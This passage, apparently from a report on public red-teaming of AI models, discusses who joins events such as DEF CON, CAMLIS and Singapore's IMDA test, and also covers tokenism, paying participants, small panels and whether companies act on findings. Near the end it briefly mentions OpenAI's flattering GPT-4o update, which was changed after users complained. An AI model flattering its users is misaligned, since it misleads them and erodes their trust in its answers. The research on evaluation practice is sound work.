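Open calls arguably still attract a narrow group, because people hear about them if they already follow AI and join if they have free time and confidence. DEF CON's participants had come to a hacker conference, and ARIA's open call, which supplied participants to CAMLIS, had especially invited professionals. Even Singapore, which recruited through partner institutes, stayed close to the research world. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six participants from Japan came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association.

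Organisers can widen the pool by seeking people out instead of waiting for them to apply. Deng and colleagues reached an 80-year-old through local advertisements, although only 11 people took part in that stage. Organisers would also have to pay participants for their time, since an unpaid event favours people who can afford to attend.

Some professionals object that untrained people waste everyone's time. IMDA's results partly counter this objection. IMDA did not expect its cultural experts to know much about AI and trained them before the exercise. Annotators accepted 60% of what the experts flagged and 61% of what online participants flagged. Each expert produced about 25 accepted cases in a short event, compared with six per online participant over 12 days, though the online participants could stop whenever they liked.

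Tokenism is a more serious charge. Singh and colleagues argue that public events let people evaluate a system a company has already built but give them no power to shape it. Such an event can make a company look accountable while it keeps every important decision. The obvious reply is to let participants make some of those decisions, as *DisaBench* did with its veto.

In the Singapore test, experts named their own countries' biases, but the organisers then chose four categories for everyone and put the rest, including caste, under "unique challenges". In regional languages, annotators accepted 77.3% of the flagged replies in that category, a higher share than in any other. The difference could partly be chance, since the category contained only 119 of the 1,380 flagged replies. Even so, a test limited to the four shared categories would have had no obvious place for them.

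Payment matters for the same reason. Deng and colleagues describe the searching behind each report as "invisible labor" and want companies that benefit from it to pay fairly. One practitioner who reviewed their tool agreed that paying only for reports would be unfair, but worried that some people would pretend to search. Paying for time, as STAR's organisers did, compensates people for searching but makes pretending a bigger problem. Organisers could limit this by checking the logs of what people tried.

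Six people also cannot represent all of Japan or India, and IMDA says that its small groups may not fully represent the diversity within each country. A panel this small can still discover harms, since only one member needs to notice a harm for the others to investigate it. But organisers need a proper sample to judge what most people in a country would accept. Even if the six were a random sample and none of them objected to a reply, the formula for zero counts would still allow up to 39% of their compatriots to object, so the panel's approval would not show that a product is acceptable to the whole group.

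### Whether companies act on the findings

Widening the pool does little good if nobody fixes the problems it finds, and there is little published evidence that organised exercises have changed products. The CAMLIS results were never published. IMDA is turning Singapore's data into benchmarks, which may lead to changes later, but its report gives no example of a developer altering a model. All ten practitioners who reviewed WeAudit's reports could see how they might use them, but this was hypothetical because the reports concerned an image generator that was not their own product.

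Several of the practitioners also wanted to prioritize reports that had surprised other users, and one explained that these were the problems likely to attract publicity. Deng and colleagues read this as concern for the company's reputation more than for the people affected. A harm that surprises nobody, because the affected group has long been used to it, would then get the lowest priority.

The clearest cases of change are Twitter's image cropping and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the companies changed after users complained. Millions of people already used both products, and the faults were embarrassing. In the 1990s, some hackers also used public pressure, publishing security holes on mailing lists to force companies to repair them.

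This record probably understates what private testing achieves. Companies have little reason to announce that they nearly released something harmful, so successful repairs before release go unreported. Ren and colleagues' interviewees describe some of these. The therapy team shortened its questionnaires because of how users reacted, and poor red-teaming results showed that a virtual fitting-room app was not ready for Apple's app store. But the managers who told red teamers to stop appear in the same interviews, so we can't assume that most findings lead to repairs.

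Organisers could put in less effort than they usually do and still find out whether a developer's next model has improved. They could save the prompts that worked, run them again on the new model, and publish how many still produce a harmful reply, although a developer might fix those exact prompts and leave similar ones alone. IMDA recommends collecting comparable data over time to track improvements in each language. But at its next event, the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether apps leak confidential data, so it is still unknown whether newer models produce the stereotypes that the first group found.
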